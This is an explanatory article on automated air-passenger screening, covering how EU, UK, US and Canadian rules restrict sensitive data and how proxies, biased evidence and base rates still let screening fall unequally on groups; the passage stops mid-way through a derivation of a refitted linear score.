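# Do bans on sensitive data reduce discrimination in automated passenger screening?

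## How does automated passenger screening work, and how can it discriminate?

Automated passenger screening uses software to choose which air travellers officials should question, search or investigate. Border agencies do most of it before a flight lands, using data from airlines. Airport security staff do some of it at the checkpoint, using body scanners. Many laws bar the software from using certain categories of personal data, called sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health. These bans are partly meant to prevent discrimination. Whether they succeed depends on all the decisions made between a booking and a search, and the software makes only some of them.

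For most of the twentieth century, police asked airlines for booking records only in particular investigations, typically with a warrant, according to *Passenger Name Records, data mining & data protection* (Korff, 2015), a report for the Council of Europe. In response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States demanded access to the booking data of everyone flying to or from the country, and the European Union adopted its own scheme in 2016. Two UN Security Council resolutions, of 2017 and 2019, now oblige all states to collect such data, according to *The European PNR Directive as an instance of pre-emptive, risk-based algorithmic security* (Orrù, 2022). In 2024, Statewatch, a civil liberties group that opposes these schemes, said that around 60 states had full systems.

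### From booking to search

Orrù, a philosopher, imagines a passenger who legally buys a ticket shortly before the flight, pays in cash and checks in 30 kg of luggage for a three-day round trip. The booking creates a Passenger Name Record (PNR), in which the airline keeps the itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage information and free-text remarks. It can also include a request for a kosher or halal meal, or a note about a disability. A second set of data, Advance Passenger Information (API), comes mainly from the passport: name, date of birth, sex and nationality, together with the flight details.

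In the EU, airlines send the PNR to a national Passenger Information Unit, usually part of the police, 24 to 48 hours before departure. Airlines may send API in one batch when boarding closes. In "interactive" systems, they send it for each passenger at check-in, early enough for the authorities to tell the airline not to let someone board.

Software then searches watchlists and police databases for people the authorities already know. It also checks each passenger against screening rules to find people nobody yet suspects. These rules are preset combinations of characteristics that trigger selection. EU law calls them "pre-determined criteria" and Canada calls them "scenarios". The *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, by Canada's national security watchdog, NSIRA, makes the Canadian process the easiest to follow. The CBSA received data on 33.9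 million inbound international travellers in 2019–20. Its software compares every passenger with every scenario and selects anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one.

If the passenger with the heavy luggage fits a scenario, an officer looks into the case by searching government databases and social media and sometimes asking the American border agency for information. If the concern remains, the officer issues a "target", a notice to colleagues at the airport to send the passenger to a secondary examination. A target does not establish that the passenger has broken any law. In 2019–20 officers issued targets for only 15% of the passengers they assessed in this way. The examination starts with questions and may go on to a search of the passenger's luggage or, with a manager's approval, their phone.

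The American process is similar. *Traveler Inspections* (2023), by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that a match places a "lookout" on the traveller, and the officer at passport control must then refer that person to secondary inspection. Officers also refer people for reasons unrelated to the software, such as missing forms or a dog's reaction to a suitcase. Between 2017 and 2021, they referred about 4% of all travellers at air and land borders, a figure that includes these other referrals.

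### Rules, scores and scanners

Analysts write screening rules by hand, and each rule either flags a passenger or does not. Statewatch gives the example of a state that flags every man aged 18 to 35 who travels to or from a particular place by a particular route. The earliest American rule was apparently cruder; Korff mentions a one-way ticket bought with cash. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2017) found that Canada's scenarios combine factors such as age, gender, the origin of the travel document, the itinerary and the length of the trip. An auditor with access can read such a rule and see exactly what it uses. Outsiders usually cannot, because EU states classify their criteria and may change them at any time.

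A learned risk score comes from a statistical model. Developers give the model records of past passengers, marked to show which ones officers caught with something prohibited, and it calculates how much weight each detail should carry. It then combines those weights into a number for each new passenger. The agency decides how high the number must be before an officer looks at the case. Some models keep adjusting their weights as results come in. A score may rest on hundreds of small correlations that no analyst chose, which makes it harder to explain why a given traveller scored high.

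It is hard to tell how far agencies have moved from rules to scores. Biometric Update reported that in 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was planning to add machine-learning models to the rules engine of a prescreening system for border agencies. In the records request *Code, financial, policy, procurement, use, and other records*, Mehrotra quotes DHS as saying that its border agency uses AI to "develop, inform, and augment" risk assessments of trade and travel data in real time. That agency listed 83 uses of AI for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), but it is unclear from the total how many score passengers. European governments publish even less about the technical details of their systems.

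Rules and scores both automate the decision about whose file an officer should open. Body scanners automate a later and narrower decision about whether an officer should pat a passenger down, and where. The scanner doesn't need the passenger's name, nationality or itinerary. Its software looks for objects under clothing and marks their location on a generic human outline.

### Where discrimination can enter

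Discrimination law forbids unjustified different treatment based on protected attributes, such as ethnic origin, religion, sex or age. The list of protected attributes is usually longer than the list of sensitive data. A screening rule that uses the sex or age on a passport may therefore comply with a ban on sensitive data and still break discrimination law.

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (Haitsma, 2023) gives examples of both from passenger profiling. An agency discriminates directly if it uses race or ethnicity as a selection criterion. It may discriminate indirectly if it selects people for flying to or from a certain country, when doing so picks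 out travellers of one background and the agency cannot justify the choice. Discrimination does not have to be intentional. Korff cites the UN Human Rights Committee, whose definition covers any distinction with the "purpose or effect" of impairing equal rights.

Whether a screening rule unlawfully discriminates often depends on its justification. Under Canadian human rights law, as NSIRA sets it out, an agency that distinguishes between travellers on a protected ground, and harms them by doing so, must show a bona fide justification. A rule that falls mostly on one nationality is therefore not automatically unlawful, but the agency needs recent and reliable evidence that its indicators predict the offence it is looking for.

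Bias can enter through the choice of indicators. An analyst may include a protected attribute in a rule, as in the example of men aged 18 to 35. A rule may instead use a proxy, which is permitted data that can stand in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated, such as a route flown mostly by members of one diaspora.

The evidence behind the indicators can be biased. American analysts write rules partly from "successful enforcement actions", in which officers stopped contraband or an inadmissible traveller, and Canadian analysts draw on past seizures and interceptions. These records reflect whom officers chose to search as well as who the offenders were. If 1% of passengers carry contraband in each of two groups of 10,000, and officers search 1,000 people from one group and 100 from the other, they can expect ten seizures from the first and one from the second. An analyst who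 counts seizures will conclude that the first group is ten times as risky, and will write a rule that sends even more of its members to be searched. Dividing seizures by searches would show that the rate is 1% in both groups.

Small numbers make this worse. NSIRA warns that indicators drawn from a handful of cases may describe only the people officers happened to catch. The American process has a similar problem at individual ports, where officers may respond to a seizure by placing lookouts, with a supervisor's approval, on other travellers coming from the same location. Watchlists also bring in other agencies' judgements. The US border agency regularly reviews its own targeting rules, but it cannot correct databases that other agencies own.

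Officer review is supposed to catch such errors, and DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* describes the department's main targeting system as a "decision support tool". Critics doubt that review is much of a safeguard. Just Security, an online law forum, points to people's well-documented tendency to defer to automated results, and Haitsma faults the EU's highest court for overlooking this tendency when it ruled on PNR screening. The Canadian figures suggest that deference has limits, since officers there cleared 85% of the passengers they assessed. But this overall rate does not show whether officers cleared members of different groups equally readily, which is what matters for discrimination.

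Officers also use their own judgement. In addition to using software, Canada lets officers choose flights and passengers by hand from the day's arrivals, using what NSIRA calls a personal "mental model" of risk. An internal evaluation found that a quarter of the country's border officers had witnessed discrimination by colleagues, according to CTV News' *One in four border officers witnessed discrimination by colleagues*. Only 16% of them reported it. These figures cover the treatment of travellers generally, so they are evidence about the officers who review matches but don't measure bias in the matches themselves.

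Scanners can disadvantage people even when the system has no record of who they are. For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2022), auditors interviewed officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American checkpoints. Supervisors at all four airports they visited, and officers in all 12 discussion groups, had seen scanners alarm frequently on transgender passengers, people in religious headwear or people with coarse hair. At that time, an officer judged each passenger's sex by eye and pressed a pink or blue button, and the software could treat a body that did not fit the choice as a possible threat. Some officers objected that this was not discrimination, because the machine alarmed on anything unusual, including sequins. They described the mechanism fairly, but the concept of indirect discrimination covers neutral mechanisms with unequal effects. The TSA had no counts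 by group, so the size of the difference was unknown. GAO later recorded that the TSA had replaced the software and removed the buttons.

### Who bears the false matches

Three measures allow comparisons between groups. The selection rate is the share of a group's passengers whom the system selects for further checks. The false positive rate is the share of a group's innocent passengers whom it selects. The hit rate is the share of a group's selected passengers for whom the check finds what it was meant to find.

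The three measures can look very different in the same system because offenders are rare. If 10 of 1,000,000 passengers are offenders, a system that catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else will catch 9 offenders and flag about 5,000 other people. Its hit rate is 9 in 5,009, or roughly one in 557.

People who overlook this effect and consider such a system accurate commit what statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Korff argues that no improvement to the algorithm can solve the problem, and that agencies should never use profiles to look for anything as rare as terrorists. The first claim is mathematically slightly too strong, because a false positive rate of 0.001% would leave about ten false matches beside the nine true ones. But such a system would have to make 500 times fewer errors than the one in the example. Orrù points out that the European Commission's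 2020 review of the EU scheme did not report the share of false positives.

The problem is smaller when an agency looks for more common offences. Canada's targeting covers contraband and illicit migration as well as national security, and on average about a quarter of its targets led to what the agency calls a "resultant" examination. That category includes useful intelligence as well as enforcement action, so the figure overstates the share of confirmed offences. The figure also covers only passengers who were still under suspicion after an officer's review. In many of the scenarios that NSIRA sampled, fewer than 5% of all the passengers who matched produced such a result. The agency also didn't track the results of random checks, so nobody could tell how much better than chance its selections were.

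Almost everyone such a system selects is innocent, so its fairness depends largely on who is falsely matched. The overall figures don't show this. The table below divides the million passengers from the example into two groups with the same proportion of offenders, and the system's overall performance is exactly the same as before.

| | Group A | Group B | All passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
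| Offenders | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Offenders caught | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| False matches | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Selection rate | 2.0% | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| Hit rate | 1 in 2,001 | 1 in 376 | 1 in 557 |

Group A makes up a tenth of the passengers but accounts for two fifths of the false matches, so an innocent member of group A is six times as likely to face a search as an innocent member of group B. An agency seldom learns whether the people it lets through were offenders, but the selection rate and the false positive rate are almost identical here, so auditors can use the first to estimate the second. The two rates differ more when the offence is common. Group A's lower hit rate suggests that the system selects its members on weaker evidence, but hit rates also differ between groups when one group contains more offenders.

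Laws against the use of sensitive data restrict the inputs of such a system. They are meant to produce a blind model, which is a rule or statistical model that does not receive the protected attribute. An auditor can check compliance by reading the agency's rules and inspecting its data feeds. Checking whether outcomes became less unequal is much harder, because the auditor needs the three measures for each group, ideally from before and after the ban. American officials told GAO that their targeting rules never use religion or disability. But their officers do not record the race, ethnicity or religion of the travellers they refer for inspection, so an auditor cannot tell from the inspection records whether the burden falls equally on those groups.

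## Which data do the bans exclude, and which related data stay in?

Laws on passenger screening restrict sensitive data in different ways. A law can forbid an agency to hold the data at all. It can let the agency hold the data but not use them in a screening rule. Or it can forbid only rules based solely on sensitive data, which lets the agency use the data in combination with other criteria.

If a passenger orders a halal meal, a ban on holding sensitive data requires the agency to delete the request when it arrives. A ban on use lets the agency keep the request, and an officer investigating that passenger could read it, but no screening rule may include it as a condition. A ban on sole reliance would stop a rule that selects everyone who orders a halal meal, but not a rule that selects everyone who orders one and has also checked in a suitcase. Those two rules would select many of the same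 people, so an agency can comply with a ban on sole reliance without much change in whom it selects.

### The EU and British rules on booking data

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive, bans both holding and using sensitive passenger data. Article 13(4) requires member states to prohibit any processing of PNR data "revealing" a person's race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health, sex life, sexual orientation or trade union membership. If a Passenger Information Unit receives such data anyway, it must delete them immediately. Under Article 6(4), the unit may never base its screening rules on these characteristics. Under Article 7(6), the police and other authorities that act on a match may not use them as the basis for a decision that significantly affects someone.

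The ban on use may add something to the deletion requirement, because an analyst can target a characteristic even after the unit has deleted the data that records it. Someone who compiles a list of given names in order to select Muslims has arguably based the rule on religion, even though no field in the record contains it. Proving that intention would be difficult, especially where the state keeps its criteria classified.

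The directive's list of sensitive data is shorter than the list of grounds in discrimination law. Recital 20, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, states that decisions should also not discriminate on grounds such as sex, colour, social origin, genetic features, language, property, birth, disability or age, none of which is named in the three articles. Neither the articles nor the recital mentions nationality.

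Much of this information is covered by Annex I to the directive, which lists 19 headings of data that airlines must send to the authorities if they have collected them. They include the passenger's name, address, payment details, full itinerary, travel agent, seat and baggage, and the names of anyone else on the booking. The heading for API data adds nationality, sex, date of birth and the country that issued the passport. A unit must delete any data outside the annex, which has no field for ethnicity or religion, but it may use the listed data, including the passenger's name, nationality and route.

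The scope of the ban depends on what "revealing" means. If data revealed ethnicity whenever someone could infer it, units would have to delete names and nationalities, and Annex I would contradict Article 13(4). The ban presumably has a narrower scope, such as data that state a characteristic or point to it directly, as a religious meal does. The directive doesn't define the boundary. EU data protection law can be much broader. The legal scholar Francesca Tassinari explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Processing of Health-Related Data* (2025) that health data under the General Data Protection Regulation include inferences about a person's health risk, whether or not they are true. Officials may draw such inferences from where someone lives or works. If units applied a standard this broad to bookings, they would have to delete much of the data that airlines must send under Annex I.

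The United Kingdom has its own PNR regulations, made in 2018 and amended since it left the EU. They bar officials from processing "sensitive or special categories of personal data", according to the Home Office's *Passenger name record data*, a summary last updated in July 2025. In British data protection law, the special categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not nationality, sex or age. The regulations allow officials to use PNR data to protect people from significant threats to public health. On the face of it, officials could trace passengers from the site of an outbreak by itinerary, but could not use a note in the booking that a passenger was ill.

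### ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visa-exempt foreigners to apply online before a short stay in Europe's Schengen area. Its screening rules will use data from the application form instead of the airline's booking. Article 33 of the ETIAS Regulation (2018/1240) lets the rules combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation.

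The same article bans risk indicators based solely on sex or age, so a rule may include either if it also includes something else. It completely bans basing risk indicators on information that reveals a person's colour, race, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, opinions, religion, trade union membership, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability or sexual orientation.

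This second list is much longer than the PNR Directive's, but the permitted indicators overlap with what it bans. Education and occupation are closely related to social origin and property, and in many countries city of residence is related to ethnicity. A rule that selected manual workers under 30 from a particular city would name only permitted characteristics. Whether it would still rely on information "revealing" social origin depends on the meaning of "revealing", which is undefined here, as it is in the PNR Directive.

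The article bars disability and genetic features but not health as such, because one purpose of ETIAS is to identify travellers who pose a high epidemic risk. The form does not ask about health. Instead, Tassinari explains, the EU's border agency will combine the permitted characteristics with information on outbreaks from the World Health Organization, the EU's disease control agency and member states. An applicant of a certain age, nationality and city might then match an epidemic indicator. Officials would check the match and could ask for a vaccination certificate or hospital invoices. The system would thus produce health data that the form does not collect. Tassinari argues that the regulation lacks specific safeguards for such data, and doubts that applicants will realise officials are processing it.

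None of this is in operation yet. Euronews reported in *Europe has officially delayed the roll out of the ETIAS travel permit* (August 2026) that the launch had been postponed indefinitely. The regulation also faces a legal challenge, which Lund and Berthélémy describe in a July 2026 analysis for the campaign group European Digital Rights. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has been asked whether the regulation defines its purpose of assessing "security risks" precisely enough. The definition covers threats to public policy, internal security or international relations.

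### Transfers to the United States and Canada

The EU's 2012 PNR agreement with the United States is more permissive than the PNR Directive because it lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) receive sensitive data. DHS must filter and mask the data with automated systems. Officials may view or use the masked data only when someone's life is in danger, and a senior manager must approve each case. DHS must delete the data within 30 days unless it needs them for a specific investigation or enforcement action.

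The EU and Canada negotiated a similar clause in a 2014 draft agreement. The Court of Justice rejected it in Opinion 1/15 (2017). It held that the general aim of fighting terrorism and serious crime could not justify transferring sensitive data, and that an agreement with Canada would have to exclude such data. The American agreement predates that opinion.

Canada's own practice excludes fewer kinds of data than any of these regimes. Its border agency removes data on health and sex life but not on ethnicity or religion. Canadian human rights law still requires a justification for scenarios that disadvantage travellers based on ethnicity or religion. The country's privacy commissioner found that the scenarios explicitly use age, gender and the origin of the travel document.

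The table compares these regimes. "Allowed" means only that the ban on sensitive data does not exclude the characteristic. Discrimination law may still forbid a particular rule that uses it.

| Regime | Ethnicity | Religion | Health | Nationality | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU PNR Directive | Barred | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| UK PNR regulations | Barred | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
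| ETIAS screening rules | Barred | Barred | Restricted: disability and genetic features barred, epidemic risk assessed | Allowed | Restricted: not as sole basis | Restricted: not as sole basis |
| EU–US PNR agreement (2012) | Restricted: masked, emergency access | Restricted: masked, emergency access | Restricted: masked, emergency access | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU–Canada transfers, as Opinion 1/15 requires | Barred | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
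| Canada's removal of data | Not removed | Not removed | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Nationality is the only characteristic that every regime allows without restriction. Border agencies need it because it determines who requires a visa, but it is also closely correlated with ethnicity and religion.

### What a filter catches and what it misses

Airlines record many special requests as standard four-letter codes, such as KSML for a kosher meal, MOML for a Muslim meal and WCHR for a wheelchair. Software can easily filter these codes by checking each one against a list and deleting or hiding the matches. The EU–US agreement relies on this method and required DHS to give the European Commission a list of the codes and terms it would filter out.

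Somebody must decide which data go on the list of exclusions. A request for a kosher meal clearly belongs there. The code AVML, for an Asian vegetarian meal, is less clear, because many Hindus and Jains choose it but so do people who just like the food. A request for a low-salt meal may reflect a heart condition or a preference. Adding such codes to the list removes hints about religion and health, but also a good deal of harmless information.

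Free-text remarks are harder to filter. A travel agent can write anything in them, for example that a passenger is flying to a dialysis appointment or needs a seat near fellow pilgrims. Software that searches for listed words will miss misspellings, unusual abbreviations and languages that its developers did not consider. It may also remove innocent text, such as an address on Church Street if "church" is a listed word.

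For EU states, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely dealt with this problem in its June 2022 judgment *Ligue des droits humains* by excluding most "general remarks" from the data units may receive. Annex I allows such remarks, including information on children who travel alone. The judges found the phrase too open-ended because it put no limit on what airlines could send. They held that units may receive only the details the heading expressly lists, such as an unaccompanied child's name, age, sex and languages, and guardians' contact details. Annex I has no separate heading for meals or assistance, so this reading appears to exclude those requests too, whatever code the airline uses.

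The Court also narrowed other headings. Contact details may cover only the passenger, not an emergency contact or a relative who made the booking. Payment information must concern the air ticket. Frequent-flyer information may include a passenger's status and membership number, but not the purchases that earned the status.

These cuts remove data that state a characteristic or come close to stating it, but a reader can still infer characteristics from the remaining data. The Court acknowledged that PNR data, taken as a whole, may reveal a passenger's relationships, financial situation, diet or state of health, even where a single heading reveals little. For example, a baggage record might mention a wheelchair, the names on a joint booking may suggest a same-sex couple, and a travel agent may specialise in pilgrimages. The Court nevertheless accepted the headings for baggage, fellow travellers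 and travel agents as sufficiently precise.

Filters also remove sensitive data only from the record they are applied to. An officer who reviews a match may consult other sources. Where the agency permits searches of social media, as Canada's does, a profile can reveal what the filter removed from the booking. In the EU, Article 7(6) would still forbid the police to base their decision on that information, but software cannot enforce that ban by deleting a field.

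### What the Court of Justice added in 2022

The *Ligue des droits humains* case began in Belgium, when a non-profit organisation of that name challenged the national law implementing the PNR Directive. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023) reports that the Belgian Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice upheld the directive only by reading strict conditions into it, and one commentary on the judgment is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

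The Court held that the words "in no circumstances" in Article 6(4) cover indirect as well as direct discrimination. A unit must define its criteria so that, even if they are worded neutrally, applying them does not put people with the protected characteristics at a "particular disadvantage".

The Court's reading restricts a rule's effects as well as its inputs, so deleting sensitive fields is not enough. Suppose a unit selects passengers who book through small travel agencies and pay in cash. The rule contains no sensitive data. But if most of the passengers who book this way belong to one ethnic minority, the rule may put that minority at a particular disadvantage, in which case the unit would have to change it.

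Units are poorly equipped to meet this requirement. To find out whether a rule disadvantages an ethnic group, a unit would normally compare selection rates between groups, but Article 13(4) forbids it to process PNR data that reveal passengers' ethnicity. The directive requires each state to report, at a minimum, how many passengers' data it collected and exchanged and how many passengers it identified for further examination, but the state need not break down either number by group.

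The ruling on indirect discrimination covers only the characteristics listed in Article 6(4), which do not include sex, age or nationality. Passengers disadvantaged on grounds of sex or age must rely on the general requirement that screening be non-discriminatory, and on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But the ruling's wording on justification seems unusually strict. Discrimination law normally permits a neutral rule with unequal effects if the agency can justify it, but the passage on indirect discrimination does not mention this possibility. National courts may still allow a justification, since the Court also required criteria to be proportionate, which involves weighing a rule's benefits against its harms.

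Under the judgment, units cannot "generally" rely on the sensitive characteristics, but they may consider how people behave when they prepare for a flight and travel, if experience suggests that such behaviour is linked to terrorism or serious crime. They must also take account of exonerating circumstances, so a rule that counted cash payment and heavy luggage against a passenger would have to allow for facts in the passenger's favour. The ban on discrimination also covers the databases against which units compare passengers. The Court limited these to databases of people or objects sought or under alert, and required that people be entered on objective, non-discriminatory grounds.

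#### Self-learning systems

Because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, the Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also objected that such systems are opaque. If nobody can understand why a system matched a passenger, a reviewer cannot check the match properly, and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it as discriminatory.

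Kuşkonmaz describes this as a de facto ban on machine learning, but the wording allows a narrower reading. Developers could train a model on past cases, fix its weights and have analysts approve it before use. The model would then no longer change itself, so it might count as pre-determined. The objection about opacity would still apply if the model combined hundreds of weak correlations that no reviewer could follow. A fixed score with a few readable weights has a better chance of being lawful. The ruling binds EU states that apply the PNR Directive and has no direct effect on American or Canadian systems.

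#### Human review

The directive already required a person to review every automated match before the unit passes it on. The Court made this review central to its judgment because so many matches turn out to be wrong. The Commission's 2020 review did not report the share of false positives, but the judges drew a figure from a working document annexed to it. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five out of six of the people the software had identified. This figure combines watchlist matches with matches to screening rules, so it does not show how accurate the rules were. It also does not show that the remaining people were offenders, since the reviewers had only upheld their matches.

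Under the judgment, reviewers must look for discriminatory results as well as false positives. States must give them clear and objective criteria, and units must document the reviews. A unit may not pass on a match if the review produces no reasonable suspicion or the unit has reason to believe the processing led to a discriminatory result. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer.

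A reviewer who examines one passenger at a time can spot a rule that openly targets a group, or a match based on little besides a foreign-sounding name. Unequal selection rates are much harder to see. In the earlier example, someone could review all 2,000 false matches in group A and find nothing unusual in any single file. Only comparing group A's selection rate with group B's would reveal the disparity. Even passengers the reviewer clears have already had their data examined more closely than other people's, because review comes after the initial selection.

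The Court therefore required that a unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority be able to inspect the criteria. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, although the authorities need not disclose the criteria to them at that stage. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless state security is at risk.

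### The draft border security agreement with the United States

A new agreement between the EU and the United States could weaken some of these protections. Since 2022 the United States has required countries that want visa-free travel for their citizens to join an Enhanced Border Security Partnership, under which the two sides search each other's databases to screen travellers. On 1 May 2026 Statewatch published a leaked draft, dated 16 April, of the EU's framework agreement. Negotiators sent member states a revised text in June.

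According to Lund and Berthélémy, who oppose the agreement, Article 20 of the draft defines sensitive data much as EU law does, and includes political opinions and biometric data. But it permits processing such data under "appropriate safeguards", and EU law already requires the safeguards it lists for ordinary personal data. EU governments had instructed their negotiators to allow transfers of sensitive data only where strictly necessary and proportionate in the individual case. Under the draft, the automated reply to a successful search would include a photograph of the traveller if available.

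The draft would also allow the exchange of risk assessments. American officials could query a European database if they had "reason to believe" that a traveller posed a genuine risk to public security or public order. That reason could come from a risk scenario or a pattern in past data. If they found a match, the European authority would have to assess immediately whether it related to such a risk, taking account of convictions, immigration violations and security threats. It would then share any "indications of risk" if its country had authorised this in a separate bilateral agreement. For a traveller already at the border, the answer would have to arrive in near real time, so Lund and Berthélémy conclude that nobody in Europe could meaningfully review it first.

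On the American side, Article 21 would permit fully automated decisions with serious consequences for the traveller if domestic law authorised them and the safeguards included a way to obtain human intervention. Lund and Berthélémy doubt that this option would help travellers who don't know software made the decision. Under the PNR Directive, by contrast, a person must review every match whether or not the traveller asks.

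When officials decide whom to query, Article 7 of the draft prohibits "arbitrary and unjustifiable" discrimination based on race or ethnicity, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation, age or disability. Unlike the PNR Directive's list of sensitive data, this clause covers sex and age. But it omits political opinions, even though the draft's definition of sensitive data includes them. Lund and Berthélémy fear that American officials could select travellers for a query because of political views expressed on social media.

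## How can a system sort people by an attribute it never sees?

A system can sort people by an attribute it never receives if other data can take that attribute's place. Bans on sensitive data often rest on the opposite idea, called fairness through unawareness, that software cannot discriminate by an attribute it does not receive. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, defines this strictly to mean that developers may use the attribute neither to build a score nor to set the threshold above which the system selects someone. Charpentier calls the approach popular but "a very bad idea" because other data can substitute for the attribute. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, accept that leaving out the attribute does not guarantee fairness, but argue that it often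 makes outcomes more equal with little loss of accuracy. Both can be right, because the effect depends on how well the remaining data predict the attribute and how the model used the attribute before it was removed.

### Single proxies

Some data come close to revealing what a ban excludes. Tactical Tech's *Booking Flights* quotes a security manager at Swiss International Air Lines, who told a border security conference in 2016 that an airline begins to learn something about passengers when they request a vegetarian, kosher or Muslim meal. The airline later told Middle East Eye that it did not pass requests for special meals or wheelchairs to the authorities, but other airlines may. ICAO's *Passenger Name Record (PNR) data*, a 2019 leaflet from the UN's civil aviation agency, explains that airline systems send the whole record and that states must do their own filtering. Whether a meal code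 can serve as a proxy therefore depends largely on how the receiving state filters the record.

A name can suggest a passenger's sex, ethnic origin or religion, and border agencies need names to search watchlists. Guesses based on names are often wrong about individuals, such as people who have converted, married into another community or been adopted. A rule that used names would still shift the burden of searches onto a group if those guesses were right more often than chance.

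Routes work in a similar way. Most people on a flight between a large city and a small regional airport abroad may have family in that region. The country that issued a passport usually matches the holder's nationality, and a passport issued by a consulate abroad suggests that the holder belongs to a diaspora. Language is an even more direct clue to origin, and an officer may find out a passenger's language from a remark in the booking or a social media profile.

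Other proxies are hard to anticipate because they come from ordinary behaviour. Charpentier recounts how, in 2015, Noah Deneau searched anonymised New York taxi records for drivers who were inactive during the five daily Muslim prayer times and found four who might fit. This does not prove that any of them was Muslim, but no list of sensitive data would have included the times when a taxi was idle.

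The strength of a proxy depends on how much more common it is inside a group than outside. If 60% of one group and 5% of everyone else fly a certain route, flying it is 12 times as common inside the group. A kosher meal request may be far more distinctive. But if most Jewish passengers do not order one, a rule that relies on the request will miss most of them.

### Several weak proxies together

A system can infer an attribute it never sees by combining details that are each only weakly related to it. Suppose a group makes up 10% of passengers, so the odds that a random passenger belongs to it are 1 to 9. If members are twice as likely as other passengers to use a certain departure airport, learning that a passenger used it raises the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. Four more details of the same strength, such as travel agency, length of stay, form of payment and ticket type, raise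 the odds to 32 to 9, or 78%.

This calculation assumes that the details are independent within each group. In real bookings they are correlated. Passengers who use the same travel agency often leave from the same airport, so the second detail adds less information than the first.

Learned scores can use much weaker correlations because they can combine so many. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing were slightly more common among American women than men. One visit is very weak evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history can reveal it fairly reliably. Suppose there are two equally large groups and a set of independent features, each following a bell curve whose average differs between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best guess of a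 person's group is right 54% of the time with one feature, 69% with 25 features, and 84% with 100.

The chapter calls such combinations redundant encodings. According to the chapter, if developers remove a sensitive attribute from a large dataset and retrain the model, they will get essentially the same classifier, because training recovers the attribute from the other features. It makes an exception for small sets of features that researchers have chosen to be roughly independent, which may contain no good substitute for the attribute.

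Passenger data lie between these extremes. ICAO notes that some bookings are very detailed, while others contain little more than a name, an itinerary, a generic contact and a ticket indicator. Even so, commercial firms infer personal characteristics from travel data. ForwardKeys, a travel data company, says it approximates travellers' nationality from factors including their point of origin, itinerary, ticket issuing office and length of stay. *Relative Label Encoding for the Prediction of Airline Passenger Nationality* (Mottini and Acuna-Agost, 2016) addresses the same task with machine learning. Border agencies already have nationality from passport data, but the technique could be applied to other attributes. These services do not show how accurately an agency could classify a particular passenger, however, because a firm that only wants correct totals can tolerate many errors about individuals.

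### A rule that never mentions the group

A handwritten rule can produce most of the effect of selecting people by a protected attribute, without any machine learning. Suppose 10% of 100,000 passengers belong to group A, and a certain route carries 60% of group A and 5% of everyone else. In both groups, 20% of passengers book late, whichever route they fly. If the law forbids an analyst from selecting late bookers who belong to group A, the analyst could select late bookers on that route instead.

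| | Group A | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Passengers on the route | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| Selected by late booking and group | 2,000 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| Selected by late booking and route | 1,200 (12%) | 900 (1%) |

The ban spares 800 members of group A from selection and narrows the gap between the groups' selection rates from 20 percentage points to 11. But even with the ban, members of group A are 12 times as likely as other passengers to be selected, and they make up 57% of the people selected. The twelvefold difference comes entirely from the route, since late booking is equally common in both groups.

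Adding conditions can make a rule target a group more precisely. If half of group A and 5% of everyone else book through a certain kind of travel agency, whatever their route, adding this condition to the rule will select 600 members of group A and 45 other passengers. Members are now 120 times as likely as others to be picked, but an auditor who looked only at the gap between the two rates would record an improvement, because it has shrunk to about 6 percentage points.

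The analyst may not have intended any of this. They may have based the rule on seizures on the route, in which case its legality would depend on how good that evidence was.

### What removal does to a learned score

Unlike a rule written by an analyst, a statistical model adjusts when developers remove an attribute and refit it. The weights on the other data change, which partly makes up for the missing attribute. For a linear score, simple algebra shows how much of the attribute's influence remains.

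Let s be 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else, and let x be a permitted feature, such as the number of bags. The model is:

score = α + βx + γs

Here α is a constant, β is the number of points for each unit of x, and γ is the number of points for belonging to group A. Developers choose these numbers by least squares, which means that they minimise the squared differences between the scores and the recorded outcomes. If Δx is the average of x in group A minus its average among everyone else, the average scores of the two groups differ by:

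gap with s = βΔx + γ

After developers remove s, the model can no longer add γ points for membership, but x still contains some information about who the members are. Let ŝ be the best linear guess of s from x. The true value of s equals this guess plus an error, and the error is uncorrelated with x. A model that has only x can reproduce the guess but not the error, so refitting gives:

score without s = α + βx + γŝ

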